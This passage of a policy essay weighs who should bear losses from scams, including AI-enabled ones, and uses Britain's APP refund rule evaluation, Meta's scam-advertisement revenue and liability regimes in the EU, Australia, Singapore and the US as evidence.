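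Phishing losses also fall on a few victims, so an average of 33 cents per person understates the harm to them. People reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of ruin, which is why they buy insurance. Herley's argument is therefore strong against asking everyone to be alert all the time, but weaker against asking a few people to take care over large payments.

### What happened with cash machines

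Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a cash withdrawal. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks insisted that their systems were not at fault, and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

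In one case, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card for the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe her, and the theft was discovered only because the clerk confessed. British banks argued that customers must have been careless, because most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home, whereas faulty systems would produce them all over the country. But thefts by branch staff also happened near the customer's home. Because the banks could reject complaints, they had little reason to look for a better explanation.

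Anderson credits the American rule with encouraging banks to invest in security, including cameras and encryption. He was advising customers who were suing British banks, so he was not neutral, but the incentive he describes is plausible. Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, adds that British banks had higher fraud losses per head even though the two countries used much the same technology. The comparison covers only two countries, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap.

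Moore finds a similar pattern in the FBI's figures for 2023. Victims reported losing $11.5 billion to crimes for which they usually bear the cost themselves, such as investment scams, and $628 million to crimes for which a bank or another intermediary usually pays, such as card fraud. He attributes the gap to incentives. But people whose bank has refunded them have less reason to complain to the FBI, and a fake investment can take far more from one victim than a stolen card can. In figures from British banks, by contrast, unauthorised fraud, which the banks generally have to refund, cost more in 2025 than APP scams did, although refund rules by then covered many APP scams too. Liability probably matters, but Moore's ratio of 18 to 1 greatly overstates how much.

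A firm that can avoid liability may choose its safeguards for that purpose. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson observes that many security systems serve at least as much to shed liability as to reduce risk. A general warning on a payment screen could easily work this way, because even if it changes nobody's mind, the bank can later point out that the customer clicked past it.

### How advice can crowd out other measures

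Advice to individuals can do harm if it takes the place of something better. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) distinguishes policies that try to change individual behaviour within a system (the i-frame) from policies that change the system (the s-frame). Chater and Loewenstein, both behavioural scientists, had long favoured the individual approach but now consider it a mistake, because its results were modest and it led many researchers to describe social problems as failings of individuals. According to Bownds's summary of the argument, *How focusing on individual-level solutions has led behavioral public policy astray* (2022), this focus also helps companies that oppose systemic change.

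Much of the advice about AI scams comes from firms that could take on more of the work. UK Finance, which represents the banks, tells people to be "continually vigilant". That does not make the advice wrong or insincere, and advice can coexist with safeguards. Singapore's government ran public campaigns while it imposed payment holds. But the two can compete for limited budgets and political attention. A regulator can guard against this by refusing to count awareness campaigns towards a firm's duty to prevent fraud, so that firms cannot substitute them for safeguards.

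### Meta and scam advertisements

A firm may be the cheapest cost avoider and still lose money by preventing the harm. Internal documents that Reuters obtained in 2025 suggest that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was in this position (articles reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that people saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

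According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If a company can only ban an advertiser or do nothing, that threshold makes sense when banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent one in business. That is hard to believe once the victims' losses are counted. Meta also had a third option, which was to charge suspected fraudsters more. This made them less likely to win the auctions that decide which advertisements people see, but Meta earned more from the suspected fraudsters who still won.

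Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue, or another $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. It expected fines of at most $1 billion, so on those numbers verification was a bad investment for Meta, regardless of how much it would have saved the public. Another internal analysis found that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion, almost as much as verification worldwide. Unlike the expected fines, a rule imposing that liability could have changed Meta's calculation.

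Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also denied that Meta acts against scams only when forced to, and said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta did plan to reduce the figure gradually, to 7.3% of revenue by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

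Even if the true share was half the estimate, Meta would have earned about $8 billion a year from such advertisements, so its incentive would have been much the same. Its response to Taiwan's law also suggests that financial incentives affect its decisions. Officials there threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, and Meta verified the advertisers. But its system then showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries, so some of the harm moved there.

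A small test by Reuters also suggests that penalties matter. For *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026), a reporter submitted an advertisement promising returns of 10% a week. It ran in Britain, where Meta faced no fine for scam advertisements. In Australia, where the fine can reach A$50 million, Meta blocked it and asked for proof of authorisation. One advertisement proves little, though Meta credited an improved checking process in Australia.

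American courts may now decide how far a platform is responsible. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that it profited from scam advertisements and helped to create some of them with its AI tools (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). In an earlier case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Nobody could keep out all such content, but the cheapest cost avoider test requires only the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

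### The case for leaving some of the burden on individuals

People may become careless if someone else covers their losses. Economists call this moral hazard, and it also applies to firms, as the British banks showed when they could blame their customers. Dishonest claims are a related worry, but Anderson cites an estimate that they cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year under the old American rule. That estimate is more than thirty years old and does not measure carelessness, on which the next section has better evidence. A refund also seldom makes up for the fear, shame and lost time, so people still have some reason to be careful. If that is not enough, the law can make them bear a small part of the loss.

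People should be free to take risks with their own money, but a bank that has to refund bad outcomes will be tempted to block anything unusual, including a loan to a friend or a speculative investment. Banks should therefore be liable only for losses caused by deception. A bank would then refund a customer who was tricked into buying shares in a company that does not exist, but not one who bought shares in a real company that failed, because she chose that risk.

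Privacy is a harder problem, because firms can prevent fraud only if they can see it. A duty to stop romance scams could push a messaging service to read private conversations, or an AI company to keep records of what lonely people tell its chatbot. Regulators can reduce this intrusion by preferring safeguards that use data a firm already holds. A phone network doesn't have to listen to a call to see that it comes from abroad, and a bank can check the receiving account without reading any messages. When firms share information, an account number is often enough. These safeguards will miss some frauds that closer monitoring would have caught, but protecting privacy may justify that.

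A liable bank may also drop customers who seem likely to be defrauded. Suppose a bank earns £60 a year from an older customer, and each year she has a 1% chance of losing £10,000 that it would have to refund. The bank's expected refund is £100 a year, so it would gain by closing her account. Migrants who send money abroad might lose their accounts for a similar reason. Requiring banks to offer everyone a basic account helps, but a basic account is a poor substitute for an ordinary one. Banks could instead pay part of their refunds from a common fund, to which each contributes according to its size. A bank would then save less by turning away risky customers, but it would also gain less by protecting them, so the fund should not cover refunds in full.

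Customers will pay for these protections through higher fees, but victims already bear the cost of fraud. In the earlier example, a bank that runs the check and refunds the remaining losses spends £3.5 million, or £3.50 per customer. Without the check and refunds, 1,000 people lose £5,000 each, a total of £5 million. Unfairness is a better objection than the total cost, because a flat fee makes someone with £200 in her account help to insure someone with £200,000. A cap on refunds, or a charge that rises with the balance, would reduce that subsidy.

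Finally, the target may know things that no firm can know, such as whether she ordered a sofa or whether her daughter is at work today. But she may not use that knowledge in time. Moore, a professor of cybersecurity, describes losing $789.99 to a false PayPal request. His wife occasionally bought things from people online, so he texted her to check whether she expected the request. They misunderstood each other, and he paid. It makes sense to ask people for what only they know when it matters, and to expect them to report a fraud quickly once they discover it. But they should not have to recognize without help that there is something to check.

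### When a deceived person insists on paying

John Stuart Mill considered a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought an adult who knows the danger should be free to cross it.

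A customer who believes she is paying her daughter's bail is like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Stopping the payment respects what she wants, which is to help her daughter. But banks are rarely certain that a payment is fraudulent. They have a risk score, and most customers with a high score are making legitimate payments.

How certain a bank should be depends on what the stop costs an honest customer. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the payment, *s* the share of it that a stop would save on average if the payment is fraudulent, and *D* the cost of the stop to an honest customer. Stopping the payment does more good than harm if

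p × s × L > (1 − p) × D

Suppose a bank can save half of a fraudulent £20,000 payment by stopping it. If a day's delay costs an honest customer £50, the bank should hold the payment whenever the probability of fraud is above about 0.5%. If the bank freezes her whole account for a month and this costs her £5,000, the probability should be above 33%. The bank therefore needs much more evidence for a long freeze than for a short hold. *D* should also include the insult of being overruled about one's own money, even though nobody can put a price on it.

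A bank should consider more than the probability of fraud when deciding whether to stop a payment. Stopping it is easiest to defend when the money would be hard to recover and the customer is wrong about a fact that someone can check, such as whether her daughter is in custody. The bank should use the time to check that fact and show her the specific evidence, ideally while she is off the phone with the caller. Someone with no stake in the payment should review a longer stop, since a bank that would have to refund her has its own reasons for refusing the payment.

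Suppose she then says that she understands the man may not exist and wants to send him the money anyway. She is no longer deceived in the sense that justified the stop, so the bank should normally let her pay. She should then bear the loss, because otherwise the bank would have to pay for respecting her wishes. But a scammer can coach her to say the right words, and a bank could treat its conversation with her as a formality. The exception should therefore apply only after a real delay, a conversation with someone independent and a clear account of the evidence.

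The hardest case is someone who sees the evidence but cannot believe it, because the scammer has spent months preparing her to distrust everyone else. Persuasion has failed, and she is still acting on a false belief. A temporary restriction, such as Singapore's police orders, seems justified if her savings or home are at stake, provided that she can appeal to someone independent and that each extension requires fresh evidence. Some of these payments also harm others by funding compounds that hold trafficked workers and use them to defraud more people. Still, a competent adult should not lose control of her money indefinitely because she is easy to deceive.

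### Who should bear primary responsibility

The five questions point to different parties for different harms.

| Party | When it should bear primary responsibility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | It runs the model and can recognise the misuse on its own service, or it designed the system to manipulate | A voice clone made without the speaker's consent |
| Platform | It takes money to show people the fraud, or leaves it up after a credible report | A paid advertisement with a deepfake of a minister |
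| Telecoms firm | Its network data reveal the deception without anyone listening to the call | A foreign call that displays a local number |
| Bank | The login, the payment or the receiving account shows signs of fraud, or the bank chose a weak identity check | An account that a cloned voice can open |
| Employer | Its procedures let one deceived employee send the money | A secret transfer ordered on a video call |
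| Individual | She knew the risk and accepted it, or is making a dishonest claim | A speculative investment in a real company |

With an open-weight model, responsibility for stopping a particular fraud has to pass from the developer to firms further down the chain. When manipulation involves no payment, there is often no such firm, and the obvious choice is the company that runs the chatbot, because it can see the conversations, change the design and earn money from longer use. An employee who follows a bad procedure should not have to repay her employer, because she could not have changed the procedure.

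Sharing a loss can weaken everyone's incentive to prevent it, even if it sounds fair. Suppose a safeguard costing £3,000 would prevent a £5,000 loss, and the law splits such losses equally between a platform and a bank. Each would save only £2,500 by buying the safeguard, so neither would buy it, even though it costs less than the loss. If one firm can clearly prevent the loss more cheaply, it should bear the whole loss. Sharing works better when each firm has its own inexpensive precaution, or when each holds part of the evidence, such as when a platform sees the fake profile and a bank sees the payment.

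One way to keep the incentives strong is to list the safeguards each firm must have and charge the loss to any firm that omitted one. If several firms omitted safeguards, they share the loss. If none did, it goes to the firm that can spread it best, usually the bank. Whoever bears the loss, the victim should be able to claim from one place, because she can hardly prove which advertisement, phone call or mule account was decisive. Her bank can refund her and then recover the money from the firm at fault, provided it has a legal right to do so. Without that right, a platform could keep earning from the fraudulent advertisement while the bank paid for the losses.

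## What happened where the law moved the burden to firms

Britain offers the best test of whether firms prevent more fraud when they have to cover the losses. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, covers the rule's first year.

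### The British refund rule

Under a voluntary code that began in 2019, many large banks already refunded some victims. In 2023 the banks that had signed it refunded 68% of what their customers lost, while most others refunded 17%. Among the 14 largest banking groups, the share still ranged from 24% to 85% in the months before the new rule, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). The bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing. A claim now works like this:

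1. The customer reports the scam to her own bank, which must notify the receiving firm within two hours.
2. Her bank decides whether the claim qualifies. It has five business days, but can pause the clock to gather information, up to a limit of 35 business days.
3. If the claim qualifies, the bank refunds her up to £85,000 and may deduct an excess of up to £100.
4. The receiving firm pays her bank half of the refund.

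The regulator first set the cap at £415,000, as FF News reported, and later lowered it to £85,000. The change affected few people. In the first year, the firms in the evaluation received 108 refundable claims above £85,000, fewer than one in a thousand.

The limits on which payments are covered matter more. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay through Faster Payments, Britain's instant payment system, or CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers. It does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers within one bank or disputes about poor-quality goods. It also excludes transfers to the customer's own account elsewhere, unless someone else controlled that account. Cash is not covered either, so Sharon Brightwell would have had no claim under the rule if she had lived in Britain.

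Splitting refunds equally between the sending and receiving firms gave all receiving firms a new reason to look for mule accounts. But for banks that had signed the old code, it halved the cost of scams they would have refunded anyway. Frontier Economics acknowledges that this could weaken those banks' incentive to stop outgoing payments. The banks said in interviews that they had kept investing, and that the rule had mainly given them more reason to check incoming payments.

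### The customer's standard of caution

A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness, in failing to do one of four things:

- consider a clear warning that the payment is probably a scam;
- report the scam promptly once she knows of it, and within 13 months of the last payment;
- answer the bank's reasonable questions about the claim;
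- report the scam to the police if asked, or let the bank do so.

The bank cannot apply this standard to a customer whose vulnerability made it materially harder for her to protect herself.

Only the first duty concerns what the customer does before the money leaves her account. It is grade 3 on the vigilance scale because she has to respond to a prompt, but she doesn't lose the refund over an ordinary mistake. The other three duties apply after the scam, when she is no longer under the criminal's influence and can reasonably be expected to cooperate.

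The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care between October 2024 and March 2026, and 2% in the last three months of that period. These figures are a poor measure of how careful customers are. Among firms that rejected claims on this ground, the most common reason was that the customer had not answered questions about the claim. Most larger firms used this ground rarely or never, and one told regulators that it had never done so because the threshold was so high. Another firm rejected 28% of its claims by value.

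Firms also disagree about who is vulnerable. The share of claimants identified as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across firms, probably because firms judge vulnerability differently and have different customers.

The 13-month limit may be a bigger obstacle than the duty to heed warnings. Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims, found that people took an average of about 18 months to report investment scams. Its 594 cases may not be typical, and the limit runs from the last payment rather than the first. Still, some victims will probably discover the fraud too late to claim. The evaluation could not measure this because its data covered only 12 months of the rule.

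### What happened to losses

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group. It instead compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025, and treated the months in between as a period when firms were preparing. It collected monthly data from 23 firms and based its estimate of losses on 19 of them, which together handle 95% of Faster Payments. To make the periods comparable, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months and adjusted for a yearly summer peak.

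On this basis, losses were about 21% lower after the rule began, a reduction of £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year. Changing the assumed start of the firms' preparations gave estimates between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a drop in payments does not explain the result.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the rule caused. Losses in the first half of 2024, before any firm had to pay under the rule, were already 18% lower than a year before, according to the regulator's earlier data. Firms may have acted early, because the regulator had published its final policy in December 2023. But more firms also introduced payee name checks in October 2023 and October 2024, and a law that took effect in late October 2024 let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. On the other hand, Frontier Economics argues that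 better AI tools and the growth of online payments would have increased fraud without the rule, in which case 21% understates its effect. A comparison of two periods cannot show which of these influences was larger.

The differences between firms are more persuasive. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no cut at all. For outgoing fraud, the five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while the five best had changes ranging from a 36% cut to a 64% increase. Liability should produce this pattern, because the worst firms had the most to lose.

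Some of the improvement may have happened anyway, since unusually bad figures tend to move back towards the average. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because smaller payment firms had much higher rates of incoming fraud in several successive reports. But liability was not the only pressure on them. At Guavapay, nearly 11% of incoming transactions were scams, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, ordered it to stop taking on customers.

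Firms' own accounts suggest that the rule mattered. One that had not signed the old code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its defences. It then introduced payment holds, closer monitoring of incoming money and better warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Another bank added new detection rules and a notice in its app that shows whether the bank is really calling the customer. Reports of scammers posing as that bank fell by more than 70%. Both figures are self-reported, and the first firm's losses could look low simply because its forecast was too high.

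Publishing fraud figures had much less effect than making firms liable. Since October 2023, the regulator has published how much fraud passes through the largest banks and how much they refund. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but few named them as a main reason to invest in prevention. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the banks with the worst results.

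### Why UK Finance reported a rise

UK Finance's figures show APP losses rising by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation. The main difference is that UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the customer makes the payment. If a customer paid into a fake investment in March 2024, reported it in June 2025, and the bank closed the claim that summer, UK Finance would include the loss in its 2025 total, even though she paid before the rule existed. Frontier's main estimate would exclude it because she took more than six months to report it.

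Delayed reports probably explain much of the rise in investment scams, but they explain the rise in other scams less well, because victims of purchase scams, the most common kind, usually notice quickly that their goods have not arrived. Without investment scams, UK Finance's figures for the second half of 2025 were 21% higher than for the second half of 2023. Frontier Economics' data show a similar rise of 20% when sorted by the date of the claim. Frontier uses this comparison to show that the two sources agree, but both also show claims rising.

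Fraud may have been increasing again by the end of the first year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month in 2023 to an average of 34,700 after the rule began, but it reached 44,600 in June 2025. Most of the increase came from low-value scams, and some criminals had started asking for several small payments to avoid the banks' checks. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total so far. Some of that growth was predictable, because victims of slow scams from the rule's first year were beginning to claim. The 21% is therefore an estimate for one year, and losses may not have stayed that low.

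### Refund rates of 65%, 88% and 97%

Official statements give three different figures for how much victims get back. Frontier Economics finds that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all confirmed APP losses over Faster Payments. At many firms, those losses include payments outside the rule, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. They also include claims the bank rejected and amounts above the cap.

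The regulator's figure of 88% covers only claims that the bank accepted at least in part. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and firms accepted about 301,500 of them, or 69%. An invented example shows how a bank can refund 88% of the money in accepted claims but only 65% of all losses. Its customers lose £100,000, and it rejects claims for £26,000 of that. It accepts claims for the other £74,000 but refunds only £65,000, because of the excess, the cap and individual payments that do not qualify.

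In its announcement of the evaluation, the Payment Systems Regulator says that firms are reimbursing 97% for claims within the rule's scope, but it does not explain how the figure was calculated. The regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* also gives a figure of 97%, but for the share of claims that firms resolved within 35 days.

Of these figures, 65% is the most useful for judging how well the rule protects victims, but it counts only reported losses. In a survey for the regulator in January 2025, only about half of victims had tried to get their money back, and many of the rest thought it was impossible. The share refunded also still depends on the bank. Firms that had signed the old code refunded 73% of losses on average and the others 35%, with individual firms ranging from 21% to 94%. Differences in record-keeping and in the types of scam account for some of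 that gap.

### What the rule cost

Firms paid about the same total in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Subtracting this increase from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

That calculation omits the cost of delays to honest customers. Firms said they had added checks, mainly on riskier payments, but the evaluation did not estimate that cost or measure how often the checks were wrong. Before the rule began, the regulator had expected delays and extra steps to cost customers £6 million to £25 million a year. The higher figure would cancel most or all of the benefit. The calculation also omits a benefit, the distress that people avoid when a scam fails. Frontier Economics estimates there were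 about 34,800 fewer scams a year.

In a letter published by FF News, the Payments Association, an industry body, had warned that the rule would force some smaller firms into a "disorderly exit" from Britain, and asked for a cap of £30,000. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that more firms left or fewer entered during the first year, though firms that are losing money may take longer than that to close. The burden was also uneven, and at one firm the cost of refunds rose by 2.6% of revenue.

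### Whether customers became careless

Banks had also warned that customers would take less care if someone else covered their losses. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this. The share of claims from repeat claimants was rising, but it had started to rise before the rule and did not rise faster afterwards. Consumer groups strongly rejected the idea that refunds had changed people's behaviour.

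However, the first year was a weak test of whether refunds make people careless, because only 24% of people in the regulator's survey knew about the rule. Banks also didn't record rejections for lack of care in the same way before October 2024, so we can't tell whether the 3% is higher or lower than it would have been without the rule. Awareness may grow. Among people who had received a refund before, 53% were confident of being refunded next time, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims.

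If customers do become careless, they will probably do so first with small purchases. One payment firm said customers would not bother to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace if they expected the firm to refund them. The number of purchase-scam payments rose by more than 10% after the rule began, but criminals were also splitting payments and moving to smaller scams, which would raise the number too.

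The £100 excess could help separate these explanations. Nine of ten firms outside the old code charge it, compared with five of 11 firms that had signed the code. A regulator could ask a bank to introduce or drop the excess for a random group of customers, tell them about it, and count how many fall for purchase scams. If refunds make people careless, customers who pay the first £100 should fall for these scams less often.

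False claims are a separate problem. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded the customer had invented the scam. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but a few firms accounted for all the increase. Firms say such claims are hard to prove within the time limits, so the true number may be higher. Even so, suspected false claims came to only £2.8 million a quarter.

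### Where the fraud may have gone

Evidence of displacement is stronger than evidence of carelessness. The rule does not cover scams in which customers send money abroad. Losses to these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and the number of cases rose from about 3,200 to 11,900. Losses had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, so the timing fits a move away from British accounts.

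If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, more than half of the £73 million fall was fraud that moved abroad. The net fall would be £34 million, or about 10% of the 2023 level instead of 21%. Frontier Economics also allows for £18 million of further savings on scams that victims had not yet reported. With both adjustments, its estimate of the net benefit ranges from a loss of £4 million a year to a gain of £8 million. It still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud might otherwise have grown. That judgement is reasonable, but nobody can observe how much fraud there would have been without the rule.

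Other routes give a mixed picture.

| Route outside the rule | 2023 | 2025 | How well it fits displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments abroad | £21m | £60m | Well, because the rise began in 2024 |
| Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59m | £153m | Partly, because losses were already rising in 2023 and dipped slightly after the rule began |
| Transfers within one bank | Under 2,000 cases | Nearly 18,000 cases | Well, though the extra scams seem to be small |
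| Unauthorised fraud | £709m | £703m | Poorly, because the total barely changed |

Adding up the increases in this table and subtracting the total from the £73 million would count some money twice, because many firms had already included cryptocurrency scams in the losses that Frontier Economics measured.

Most of Frontier Economics' interviewees believed that criminals had moved at least some of their activity, and one firm said that fraudsters respond to a new control "within a couple of days". Gaps in the rule probably make it easier for criminals to move. Because a bank must refund payments to British accounts but not to foreign ones, it has less financial reason to stop payments abroad. Extending the rule to those payments would be difficult because a British regulator cannot make a foreign bank pay half the refund, but the sending bank could still be liable for its own share.

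### Platforms and telecoms firms

The British rule does not require the companies that carry scams to victims to contribute to refunds. Frontier Economics cites figures from the regulator that trace 69% of APP cases and 30% of losses to online platforms, and 12% of cases and 31% of losses to calls and texts.

Several interviewees argued that this gives the wrong firms the incentive to prevent fraud. Frontier Economics reports their view without endorsing it, because it was not asked to compare the rule with alternatives. The results partly support them. Banks said they could do very little about small, one-off purchase scams, because the payments look ordinary and an alert for each one would overwhelm their staff. A marketplace has a much better chance of spotting the fraud, because it can see a seller's other listings and any complaints about the seller.

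The Payment Systems Regulator has called for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms firms, though its refund rule applies only to payment firms. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a report for December 2026 on the platforms that fraudsters use most. The regulator also plans to consult that month on collecting such data every year and on clearer guidance about the standard of caution, with decisions due in May 2027. Publishing the data may embarrass some platforms, but the banks' experience suggests that publicity alone will not change much.

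### Liability rules elsewhere

Jurisdictions differ most in whether a firm must pay only when it is at fault. A British bank must refund an eligible victim even if it followed every rule. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 instead requires firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. A victim can seek compensation from a firm that failed to do so, first through the firm's complaints process and then through an independent ombudsman. The government chose banks, telecoms firms and some digital platforms as the first sectors, so the Australian scheme covers earlier stages of a scam than the British one. But the victim may have to wait while several firms argue about which of them failed.

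Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of guidelines in force since December 2024, gives banks and telecoms firms specific duties. Banks must, for example, block high-risk activities for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital token, send alerts about payments, and watch for accounts being emptied quickly. Telecoms firms must block texts from unauthorised senders and filter out known malicious links. If the bank has breached a duty, it bears the whole loss. If only the telecoms firm has, it bears the loss instead. If neither has, the victim bears the loss, though she can still pursue other complaints.

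The list makes it easy to tell who should pay, but the framework covers only phishing scams in which the criminal makes the payment with stolen login details. These cause a small part of Singapore's scam losses. Victims of investment scams and of criminals posing as officials get nothing under the framework, because they usually send the money themselves.

Under the European Union's Payment Services Regulation, on which negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025, banks would have to refund customers tricked by a criminal posing as their bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. Banks would also have to cover losses if they had failed to put required fraud protections in place. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to repay the bank that refunded the victim. The victim would need to claim only from the bank, and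 the platform would still be liable, which it is not under the British rule.

In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, requires banks to refund unauthorised electronic transfers. A transfer normally counts as unauthorised if a criminal tricks a customer out of her login details and makes the transfer himself, but generally not if he persuades her to make it, even though the deception and the loss may be the same. A customer's carelessness does not increase her share of an unauthorised loss, but reporting the loss late can.

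| Rule and its status in December 2026 | Who pays, and for what | After which failure | What the victim must have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK refund rule: in force since October 2024 | Sending and receiving firms pay half each for eligible APP scams, up to £85,000 | None needed | Avoided gross negligence over warnings, reporting, the bank's questions and the police |
| EU Payment Services Regulation: agreed in 2025, liability rules not yet applicable | Bank pays for scams in which the criminal posed as the bank, and for some other fraud | None needed for bank impersonation; otherwise missing fraud protections. A platform repays the bank if it left up fraud it knew about | For bank impersonation, told the bank and the police promptly and avoided gross negligence |
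| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework: law since February 2025, with duties that depend on further government instruments for each sector | Bank, telecoms firm or platform pays compensation for scam losses | Breach of its duties under the framework | Complained to the firm, then to the ombudsman if necessary |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework: in force since December 2024 | Bank, or else telecoms firm, pays for unauthorised payments after phishing | Breach of a listed duty | Reported the scam and cooperated with the investigation |
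| US Regulation E: in force | Bank pays for unauthorised electronic transfers | None needed | Reported quickly: her share is at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card or login details were lost or stolen, and can be much higher later |

A rule that makes firms pay only when they have breached a duty is fairer to a firm that took every reasonable precaution, but it gives firms no financial reason to go beyond the required steps. The British rule gives them a reason to try any measure that costs less than the refunds it saves, including measures no regulator has thought of. It is also simpler for ordinary victims, who do not have to show what the bank did wrong. But platforms pay nothing under it, so adding the European right to recover money from them would be sensible.

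None of these rules makes an AI developer pay for a scam someone carried out with its model. A company such as Meta, which develops AI and runs social networks, could be liable in Australia or the EU as a platform, but not for supplying the model. The Australian law comes closest to allowing such liability, because the government can bring new sectors under it without passing another act.

Developer liability would be difficult to enforce through individual claims. A victim of a cloned voice rarely has a recording, and even with one she may be unable to tell which company's tool produced it. A bank that refunded her would face the same problem if it tried to recover the money from the developer. Under the British rule, the victim at least does not need this evidence, because her refund does not depend on whether the criminal used AI.
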